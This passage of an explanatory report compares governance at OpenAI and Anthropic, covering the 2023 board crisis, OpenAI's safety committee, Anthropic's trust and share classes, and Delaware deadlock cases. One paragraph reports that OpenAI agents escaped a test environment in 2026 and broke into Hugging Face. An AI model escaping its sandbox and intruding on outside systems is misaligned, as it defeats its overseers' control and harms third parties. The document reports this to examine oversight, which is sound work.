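More evidence came in spring 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported this as one example of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Jurors also watched recorded testimony in which a former director who had voted for the removal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying", according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). Murati testified that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

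Musk's side stood to benefit from this testimony, and OpenAI argues that the suit is mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's AI company. Murati's evidence is harder to discount, because she did as much as anyone to bring Altman back.

People still disagree about whether safety concerns played any part in Altman's firing. A leading theory at the time was that the board thought he was commercialising the technology before proper safeguards were in place. OpenAI told its staff that weekend that the firing had nothing to do with its safety or security practices, as another article in Fortune (2023) reported, and WilmerHale later agreed.

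The former directors accused Altman of withholding what they needed to know, a complaint that fits neither version neatly. A board that learns about a major product from social media can't judge beforehand whether it is safe to release, so a dispute about candour can affect safety even if no particular model caused the dispute. The published evidence doesn't show that the four were trying to stop any particular release or experiment. They seem to have been voting on whether they could oversee Altman at all, and a director could answer yes or no without a firm view on the probability of catastrophe.

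### How staff and investors undid the vote

The board, not a court, reversed the removal, under pressure from people who had no vote. Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI ran on and could have cut it off. It was also ready to employ Altman and anyone who followed, so the employees could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Many also had a financial stake in the company.

The directors could lawfully have refused, but they would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman hadn't returned. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she was the one who would decide it. If Toner is right, the outcome was less inevitable than it now looks, and the board's worst mistake may have been appointing an interim chief executive without first securing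 her support.

The 2016 bylaws required notice of a meeting to give only its date, time and place, so 48 hours' warning would not have had to reveal the subject. A longer notice period with a published agenda would have given Altman time to win back Sutskever, who changed sides within three days anyway. The most likely result would have been a failed vote or a negotiated departure, either of which would have been less chaotic. But notice also gives a chief executive time to organise against the board, which is a serious drawback if the directors already believe that person is misleading them.

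An outside inquiry before the vote would have given the board findings to show the staff. Lawyers would also have pressed for one, because Delaware's duty of care, which covers nonprofit directors much as it does others, requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide (Foley & Lardner, 2024). However, WilmerHale's inquiry took three months, and its conclusion suggests that an earlier one might have kept Altman in office. A board could instead suspend the chief executive for a fixed period while investigators work, although suspending Altman might have set off the same revolt.

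Some witnesses at the Musk trial blamed bad advice from the old board's lawyers. Experts interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was more likely to blame. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board, and that the board may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission.

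### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and a special class of stock that gives it control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists those made to California.

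Under the memorandum, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings, these other investors hold 74% of the votes, enough to remove a director without the Foundation's support. They can't choose the replacement, but they might still remove a director who puts the mission ahead of their interests.

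Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), summarising an analysis by Schizer, reports that dismissing the chief executive now takes the votes of two thirds of the company's non-employee directors. This e-commerce newsletter is a weak source, and its arithmetic is wrong. It says that Altman, with seven voting directors on the board, needed only two allies to stay, which would be true if he could vote on his own dismissal. If Altman was the only employee among the seven, six directors could vote and four votes were enough to dismiss him, so he needed three allies.

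Whether the rule protects Altman depends on who sits on the board. In November 2023, only three of the six directors were outsiders. Under the new rule, two of those three could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever's vote.

Since then the company has added two outside directors, David Vélez, who runs the Latin American bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. On the same assumption, eight people can now vote on a dismissal, which needs six votes, so any three can block it.

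The Foundation may offer an easier route to dismissal. Its board has eleven members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, six votes could replace company directors who refuse to dismiss the chief executive. The two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would need the votes of four of the nine who serve on both, whereas a direct dismissal takes six. But the memorandum doesn't state what majority the Foundation's board needs.

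| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a company director | Foundation board | Not stated in the memorandum |
| Remove a company director | Foundation board, or shareholders | Foundation: not stated in the memorandum. Shareholders: two thirds |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Company's non-employee directors | Two thirds, according to Schizer's analysis |
| Halt a model's release | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Not stated in the memorandum |

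The Foundation cannot change this structure by a vote alone. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general has no formal veto but has time to go to court during the notice period.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee holds the power that matters most for AI risk. Altman announced in 2024 that he would lead it but left that September, apparently to settle concerns about conflicts of interest, as Morris (2024) reported in Fortune. It is now a committee of the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't serve as a company director. On safety and security questions, the committee and the company's board may consider only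 the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee can demand safeguards, and it can halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. According to a later report by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. According to the same report, the public doesn't know when or why this happened.

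The memorandum doesn't make clear what happens if the committee's vote is tied. One clause promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, while another gives it authority to halt a release. A tie would keep a model unreleased if the committee has to approve the release, but not if it has to vote to halt it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal process, an advisory group assesses the risks and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. That suggests a release goes ahead unless the committee halts it, but the contract that would settle the question isn't public.

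The written resolution of September 2024 that defines the committee's authority isn't public either. Under the 2016 bylaws, committees followed the same voting rules as the board, and a majority of directors in office decided how to appoint and remove committee members. If those rules still apply, a committee of five could act with three members present and two in favour, and six of the Foundation's eleven directors could replace the members who voted to halt a model. The memorandum requires advance notice to California of material changes to the committee's authority, but its only protection for the committee's membership is the rule about the chair.

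The hardest test so far came before any release, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in summer 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". After a server crash, the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. It also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff.

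The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models. But the strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release, and it doesn't specify whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee its investigation of the break-in.

### A director who expects danger

The memorandum required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation chose Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government's AI testing centre. Christiano joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

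In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

The OpenAI Foundation gave this as a reason for the appointment, arguing that people who will challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. Few companies have so openly put an expert worried about AI risk on the board that controls them. However, Christiano has only one of eleven votes at the Foundation and none at the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum the memorandum required.

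Critics mainly object that almost the same people sit on both boards. Directors who serve on both have to supervise decisions they helped to make, and the annual training that the memorandum requires may not be enough to keep the two duties apart. Not For Private Gain also points to an incentive for the Foundation, which will receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. That could lead the safety committee to favour speed.

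OpenAI describes the arrangement as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Some outsiders praise it with reservations. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she doubted that directors who serve on both boards could ignore the potential profits. Despite its objections, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan because the nonprofit kept the power to stop a release.

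Neither the memorandum nor the two-thirds rule protects the safety committee from the pressures that defeated the board in 2023. If the committee halted a valuable model, employees could still threaten to leave and investors could still withhold money. Employees would have less reason to revolt than they did in 2023, because a halt leaves the chief executive in place. But the committee would need to explain its decision quickly, with evidence that employees could check, and it would need its own staff to do that.

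## Anthropic's trust: outside trustees who choose most directors

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own none of its stock, choose most of its directors. The company announced the trust, which is meant to guard its mission, in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It expected to net about $117 billion from that sale and a private one alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

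The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the company's seven founders control the election of the other three. If the two sides disagree about one of the trust's four seats in particular, employees may have to decide.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its work affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to do so, and the trust exists to choose directors who will.

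### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, divides ownership and votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
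| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The main terms did not change between October and the final prospectus. Zinner's newsletter, which credits a bot as co-author, reports the same four-to-three board and 50.1% figure from the final version. It also reports an extra approval requirement for one of the trust's seats.

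The founders' voting power far exceeds their stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is roughly 1.4% of the company each, or 10% for all seven. The Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote even without their Class A votes, and issuing more stock can't dilute that majority. The filing warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

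The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of them can direct it. If they can't form a majority, the share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A stock. This is an unusual way to handle a deadlock, because it would give most of the say to public investors, who would otherwise have none. A founder who expects public investors to vote the other way therefore has a reason to compromise with the other six.

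According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, founders lose their place in the group if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are dismissed for cause. The group's 50.1% share doesn't shrink when founders leave. If three remain, two of them could direct it. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders, and the founders may also choose to give it up ten years after the offering. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to another Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That would slow down anyone trying to buy control of the company.

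The founders can't use their majority to abolish the trust's rights, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. The founders can vote down any charter change the board proposes.

### The seat that employees can decide

The trust has full discretion over three of its four board seats. The fourth is for a director the filing calls "designated". When the trust names that director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to the employees, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

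Daniela Amodei, a founder who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, sits on the nominating committee, which can oppose the trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors. The trust has that control, so Anthropic is exempt and Amodei can serve.

The designated seat matters because of the numbers. Without it, the trust's directors and the founders' directors have three seats each, so whoever fills the last seat can decide every contested vote, like the undecided member of the hypothetical safety committee. (Real directors may not be so predictable. They owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them.)

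Suppose the trustees want to hold back a model that the founders want to release. They can't order a halt themselves, because the filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they have to work through the board. If three of the trust's directors favour a halt but the designated director sides with the founders' three, the board backs the release by four votes to three.

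The trustees now vote to remove the designated director. A disagreement about one model is hardly misconduct, so the nominating committee can refuse, in which case the employees vote. If they support the committee, the director stays and the board keeps its majority for release. If they support the trust, the director goes, but the trust still has to name a successor. The committee can refuse that person too, which may require a second employee vote, and the founders can proceed with the release in the meantime.

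Only employees who hold Class E stock can vote. Anthropic is issuing this stock to its staff but not to the seven founders, who would otherwise be voting on their own dispute. Neither the filing's opening summary nor the account relayed by 凤凰网 specifies what majority employees need. If 5,000 employees were eligible and 3,000 voted, a majority of votes cast would be 1,501, while a majority of everyone eligible would be 2,501, or 83% of those voting.

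As with motions to approve or halt a release, the wording of the employees' motion would determine which side a high voting threshold favours. A low turnout could leave the seat empty if employees must vote to approve the trust's nominee, but it would put the nominee on the board if they must vote to uphold the committee's refusal.

Employees have mixed motives. Many joined because of the company's safety mission, and they are likely to know more about a troubling model than the trustees do. They may also own ordinary stock that would lose value if the company held the model back. Management decides who works there, so over several years it shapes the electorate. Anthropic's rule gives employees a lawful way to use the kind of power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023, on a narrower question and without having to make threats. A secret ballot would test their opinion better than a public letter,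 which is awkward not to sign.

### A casting vote and an empty seat

Before the offering, Anthropic had another way to break ties. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that the charter in force in early October gave the chief executive a casting vote on the board, but only if the chief executive was also a director and had no conflict of interest.

This rule matters only when the board ties, which can't happen if all seven directors vote. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by late October. For at least five months, the trust therefore lacked the majority it had the right to choose. The board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the two groups had disagreed, Amodei's casting vote would have decided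 the matter against the trust's directors.

It isn't clear whether the charter, as rewritten for the offering, still includes the casting vote. If it does, the nominating committee could help the founders just by keeping the designated seat empty, without having to win an employee vote. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that employee stock would break ties on some issues. The employees' role in the dispute over the designated seat fits that description, but it determines who sits on the board, not how a tied board decides.

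Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that nothing in the prospectus seemed to require management to leave decisions about releasing models to the board. If management can release a model without asking the board, the release would go ahead by default when the board is tied. The simplest protection for the trust would be a rule that a vacancy among the directors it chooses never reduces its share of the votes. Its remaining directors could, for example, jointly cast the missing vote until the seat is filled.

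### How trustees choose one another

The trust has five seats, and one was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

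Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. They must tell the board's nominating committee in advance, but Zinner doesn't mention any power for the committee to refuse an appointment. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

With four trustees in office, a majority is three votes, whether the rule counts only sitting trustees or all five seats. Any two trustees can therefore block an appointment. If renewing a term also requires a majority, three trustees who agree could let the fourth's term lapse, fill both empty seats with people who share their views, and control the trust within a year. This would resemble capture, and nobody outside the trust could vote on it. Longer, staggered terms would slow it down.

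The prospectus made the appointment rule public, but the trust's other voting rules are harder to establish. In October, loops found that the trust agreement was still private, along with a voting agreement that might restrict how the trust picks directors. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the rules governing the trust as undisclosed. The most important number for a divided trust is how many trustees must agree to remove a director. If removal takes three of the four trustees now in office, two who think the danger is remote can protect a director whom the other two consider reckless.

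Frazier described the arrangement as "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. The founders helped choose the first group, so the early trustees may have understood the mission well, or they may have been reluctant to oppose the people who picked them. The founders' direct influence has faded because only Shah remains from the original five.

The trust has also lost expertise on AI risk. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first trustees and left in April 2024. Anthropic says it wants trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the current four made a career in AI safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That is a fair description of the trustees' careers but a less persuasive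 prediction of their decisions, since a former central banker may be quite willing to stop something risky. Still, trustees without technical knowledge depend more on what the company tells them, and OpenAI's former directors said their own oversight failed at this point.

### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, quotes Anthropic's 2023 description of "failsafe" provisions for the trust. These would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes while the stakes were low.

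Stein-Perlman thought this might leave the trust with no real power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published how large the supermajorities had to be or who held the votes. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, trustees would have to consider those investors' reaction before every serious decision, even if the investors never used their power.

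Stein-Perlman also worried about a clause that let the company and long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust agreement. An unnamed adviser later told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. He welcomed that answer but had not been able to verify it.

Stein-Perlman then obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. It required a stockholder supermajority to change the trust's powers. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that it also required the votes of at least 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, the other two would need the votes of two trust-elected directors to change its powers. Stein-Perlman accepted that this would protect the trust well against changes to the charter, but he was still concerned that the trust agreement, which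 he couldn't see, might contain an easier way to change the trust's powers.

By October 2026 the charter had no provision that let stockholders override the trust. According to loops, even converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent could only have been in the unpublished agreement.

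According to 凤凰网, after the offering, once the founders have given up control, the trust will last until 85% of the ordinary shareholders' votes favour ending it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board agrees. The 75% figure was a share of directors, not of shareholders' votes.

An 85% threshold lets any group with more than 15% of the votes block an attempt to end the trust. If the threshold applies to all shares rather than only votes cast, it may be impossible to reach, because many small investors in public companies never vote. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering. Critics of the 2023 design worried about holdings of that size, but both companies' shares are now Class N and have no general vote. The shares normally turn into voting stock if an unrelated buyer acquires them. Even a buyer who bought both stakes would need the support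 of most other shareholders to end the trust.

Stein-Perlman's objection therefore applies much less to investors now, and the new limits on the trust come from inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as meaning that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. This is right about the designated seat, although the founders and employees can only reject the trust's choice and have no reported right to install their own. They also have no power over the trust's other three directors. But they can deny the trust a dependable majority, which may be enough on a closely divided board.

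### Ben & Jerry's and the directors Unilever couldn't dismiss

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and co-author Reiter argue that guardians whom nobody, not even investors, can remove may damage the mission they are supposed to protect. Their main example is an ice-cream company.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, the founders of Ben & Jerry's, had made political campaigning part of the business. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement kept a separate board for it. Unilever took charge of finance and operations, while the board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Most of the board's members were independent of Unilever and chose their own successors, and Unilever could not dismiss them.

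In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, because sales there were inconsistent with its values. An Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, made and sold the ice cream in Israel and the settlements. The company said it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also promised that the company would remain in Israel under a different arrangement. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, complained that Unilever had published that promise without the board's approval.

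Israel's government condemned the decision. Several American states with laws against boycotts of Israel sold Unilever investments or barred new ones, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever ended the dispute by selling the Israeli business to Zinger, who could keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

Unilever regarded the sale as an operational matter, but the independent directors thought it reversed a decision about the mission, and they sued their parent company. A federal judge refused to block the sale that August, and the two sides settled in December without publishing the terms. In November 2024, the board sued Unilever again, accusing it of suppressing the board's statements about Gaza.

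Unilever later separated its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum. In December 2025, Magnum announced a nine-year limit on service for Ben & Jerry's directors, which would end Mittal's time on the board. The merger agreement had barred the owner from dismissing directors, but the new eligibility rule had much the same effect as dismissal.

To Fried, the case shows that "you have to look beyond who are the people there now," as he told Fortune (2026), and imagine less congenial successors in a changed world. He makes the same argument about OpenAI. He doesn't expect its directors to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks they are no more constrained than the board that fired Altman, and that a structure meant to last for decades can't depend on who holds the seats today.

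Part of the Ben & Jerry's story supports him. The directors' decision imposed costs on Unilever's shareholders that the directors didn't bear, and nobody could hold them accountable for those costs. The decision also failed by its own standard, because the ice cream stayed on sale in the settlements and the owner of the business there no longer had to listen to the board.

Other parts fit his argument less well. Cohen and Greenfield had sold the company long before 2021, but they publicly supported the decision, so on this question the successors had not drifted from the founders. People also disagree about whether the decision harmed the mission or carried it out, and the merger agreement provided no way to settle that. The directors lost because Unilever owned the Israeli business and could sell it. If Unilever had also been able to dismiss them, they would probably never have made the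 announcement. That would have pleased the shareholders, but it would have made the directors what Stein-Perlman means by a guardian without power.

The agreement's deeper fault was that it gave the mission to one body and operations to another, although almost any serious decision about the mission affects operations, and it named nobody to decide which body a decision belonged to. In practice, the side that controlled the assets won. Anthropic has avoided a direct version of this mistake because its trustees choose directors, who have authority over the whole company, instead of issuing decisions about the mission for managers to carry out.

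### Who should be able to remove a guardian

Fried and Stein-Perlman disagree less than they seem to, because each has a different kind of removal in mind. A guardian is weak if the people it is supposed to restrain can dismiss it, but dangerous if nobody can. A middle option is to let people dismiss it who have no stake in the particular decision, or whose interests at least differ from those of the investors.

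Another disadvantage of permanence, for an oversight body divided over AI risk, is that it protects whichever view the majority holds. A future majority of Anthropic's trustees might conclude that catastrophe is not a real risk and elect directors who dismantle the company's safeguards. Another might conclude that no powerful model is safe enough and elect directors who stop all releases while less careful competitors continue. Either majority could renew itself year after year. Cautious and permissive people therefore both have reason to want some way to change the arrangement, even though they fear different majorities.

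Anthropic's employee vote is meant to provide a check that investors don't control. It covers only one seat, but that is enough to deny a majority to a trust that has lost the confidence of both the committee and the staff. Its main weakness is that the committee starts the process. The trust can't appeal to employees when it believes the founders' directors are acting recklessly, so the vote can restrain the trust but not the founders. A more balanced rule would let either side call a vote, perhaps with a limit on how often.

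Another option is to let an outside body, such as a court or a panel of retired judges, remove trustees on narrow grounds like neglect or a clear breach of the trust's purpose. This would not help with an honest disagreement about how dangerous a model is. That may be an advantage, since trustees whom outsiders could remove for being too cautious would soon be under pressure to be less cautious.

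None of these rules covers pressure from companies that do business with Anthropic. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and all five bought non-voting shares in the private sale. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to influence the company. But Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. If the trust's directors halted an important model, the company would still owe that money, and the founders' directors would have a strong argument, unrelated to safety, for releasing the model.

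## How company law handles boards that cannot decide

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so a deadlock on either board could end up in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a business court without juries. The court has long handled deadlocked boards, but most of these cases involve owners who disagree over money or control, and its remedies work best when people can be paid to leave.

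### TransPerfect: a profitable company sold to end a feud

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992. They became engaged in 1996, and Elting broke off the engagement a year later, but they went on running the company as co-chief executives. Elting owned 50 of its 100 shares and Shawe owned 49. Shawe's mother held the last one so that the company could call itself majority-owned by women, but Shawe treated it as his own. The two founders were the only directors.

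By 2014 each founder was blocking acquisitions, bonuses and new hires to extract concessions from the other. The trial court called this "mutual hostaging". Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending a patent case. Shawe interfered with the payroll and secretly read thousands of Elting's emails to her lawyers. Acquisitions had usually supplied 16.5% to 20% of the company's annual revenue, but it made none after 2013. It still made a profit every year.

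Elting asked the court for a custodian, an outsider whom a court appoints to run or sell a deadlocked company. Section 226 of the Delaware Code's corporation chapter allows this in three situations:

- Stockholders have met to elect directors but were too divided to replace those whose terms were up.
- The directors are so divided that the board can't get the votes it needs to act, the stockholders can't end the division, and the business is suffering or facing irreparable injury.
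- The company has abandoned its business without winding itself up.

Elting and Shawe agreed that they could not elect a board, so Elting qualified without having to prove injury. She also proved injury, with evidence that staff were leaving and clients were worried.

Deciding what the custodian should do was harder. Chancellor Andre Bouchard, who tried the case, first sent the founders to a mediator, but mediation failed. He then considered leaving them alone, but thought nobody would pay Elting a fair price for half of a company shared with Shawe. He also considered appointing a permanent tie-breaking director, but the founders were fairly young, and the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. In August 2015 he ordered a sale. Until the sale was complete, the custodian, a lawyer named Robert Pincus, would sit as a third director and vote on important matters when the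 founders disagreed.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order by four votes to one in *Shawe v. Elting*, with Seitz (2017) writing for the majority. Section 226 requires a custodian to continue the business and not to liquidate it, "except when the Court shall otherwise order". The majority thought this exception plainly covered a sale, and that selling the company whole would protect its employees better than selling it in pieces.

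Justice Karen Valihura dissented, arguing that shares are personal property and that Delaware law is explicit when it lets people lose them against their will. Nobody had found an earlier case in which the court used section 226 to force a sale on an unwilling stockholder. She also thought the court had skipped milder steps. In *Miller v. Miller*, it had appointed a custodian for two years to break ties and had forbidden a sale. In *Bentas v. Haseotes*, where four family owners had split into two pairs, it first ordered an election, then told a custodian to look for a settlement. It ordered an auction only three years later, once all the owners accepted that the company couldn't continue as it was.

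Later events give Valihura's second argument some support. Pincus served as the tie-breaking director until May 2018, longer than the custodian's term in *Miller*. *TransPerfect's Scary Good 2018* (Faes, 2019) reported that sales grew 12.5% in 2017, so a temporary tie-breaker could evidently keep the company going. But both founders knew that a sale was coming, and they might have fought harder over a permanent arrangement.

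### The auction and what followed

Pincus considered dividing the company, selling shares to the public, or having one founder buy out the other. He chose an auction open to the founders and to outsiders, and contacted about 97 firms. Shawe, who had fought the sale up to the Supreme Court, won the auction. He paid $385 million for Elting's half, according to Traynor (2022) in *Transperfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus*.

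Elting, who had asked for the sale, then tried to stop it. After Pincus signed with Shawe, the owner of TransPerfect's main competitor made an offer that would have given Elting about $7.5 million more after tax. Bouchard (2018), in *In re: TransPerfect Global, Inc*, approved the sale to Shawe. He noted the irony of Elting's position and found that Pincus had used his judgement properly. Shawe's terms were firmer and kept nearly all the staff.

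The sale ended the deadlock, and revenue rose another 14.7% in 2018, but the litigation continued. Shawe and the company fought Pincus in Delaware, New York and Nevada, where TransPerfect is now incorporated. A commentary from the Delaware State Bar Association called Shawe the ultimate "sore winner". The Delaware Court of Chancery (2024) was still ruling on objections to Pincus's fees nine years after appointing him. TransPerfect has put the cost of the custodianship at more than $50 million, though it gave that figure while attacking Pincus's lawyers. The law firm Cole Schotz, in *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company's Stock Despite Shareholder Objections*, reported a proposal for legislation in response to the 2017 ruling, but the wording of section 226 has not changed.

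An AI company's stockholders could also use section 226, but its clause on divided directors would help those who want a model released more than those who think it is dangerous, because it covers injury to "the business of the corporation" and not to the public. An investor could point to lost sales if a tied board left a valuable model unreleased. A stockholder worried about a dangerous model that was released because of a tie would have to show that the danger threatens the company itself.

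The section also applies to charities such as the OpenAI Foundation, and anyone who seeks a custodian for one must inform Delaware's attorney general within a week. But it gives stockholders the right to apply. The closest equivalent in a charity is a member, and OpenAI's documents conflict on whether the Foundation has members, so it is unclear who could apply.

### Coster v. UIP: breaking a tie by adding an owner

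UIP, a real estate services company in Washington, D.C., had two equal owners, Steven Schwat and Wout Coster. Coster died in 2015 and his widow, Marion Coster, inherited his half. Over three years, she and Schwat could not agree on a buyout. In 2018 she called two stockholder meetings to elect directors, but both votes tied and the existing directors stayed in office. They were Schwat and two company executives, Peter Bonnell and Stephen Cox, so the default outcome favoured Schwat.

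Coster asked the Court of Chancery for a custodian with full control of the company. The board responded by selling Bonnell enough new shares to give him a third of UIP, for $41,289.67. This cut Coster's stake from a half to a third, which ended the tie and removed her grounds for a custodian. The trial court found the price fair, although a valuation Coster had provided put the whole company at $7.3 million.

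In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a fair price wasn't enough to justify the sale. The sale had also taken away Coster's power to block the election of directors, so the trial court had to examine why the board made it. When the case returned to the Supreme Court, *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc* (Seitz, 2023) combined three older lines of cases into one test.

In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), a board moved its annual meeting to an earlier date and a more remote place to hamper its challengers. The board had broken no rule, but the court reversed the move, holding that an unfair act doesn't become permissible just because it is legal. *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985) let a board resist a hostile takeover if it reasonably saw a danger and its response was proportionate. In *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988), a board had filled only seven of its fifteen possible seats. An investor asked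 stockholders to enlarge the board to fifteen and elect eight new directors, who would form a majority. The board quickly added two directors itself, which left only six seats to fill. The judge ruled against the board, while accepting that its directors sincerely believed the investor's plan could ruin the company.

Under the combined test, a board that interferes with an election of directors, or with a stockholder vote in a contest for control, has to justify itself in two steps:

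1. It must have faced a real threat to an important corporate interest, and acted from proper motives and not to keep itself in office. A belief that it knows better than the stockholders what is good for them doesn't count as a threat.
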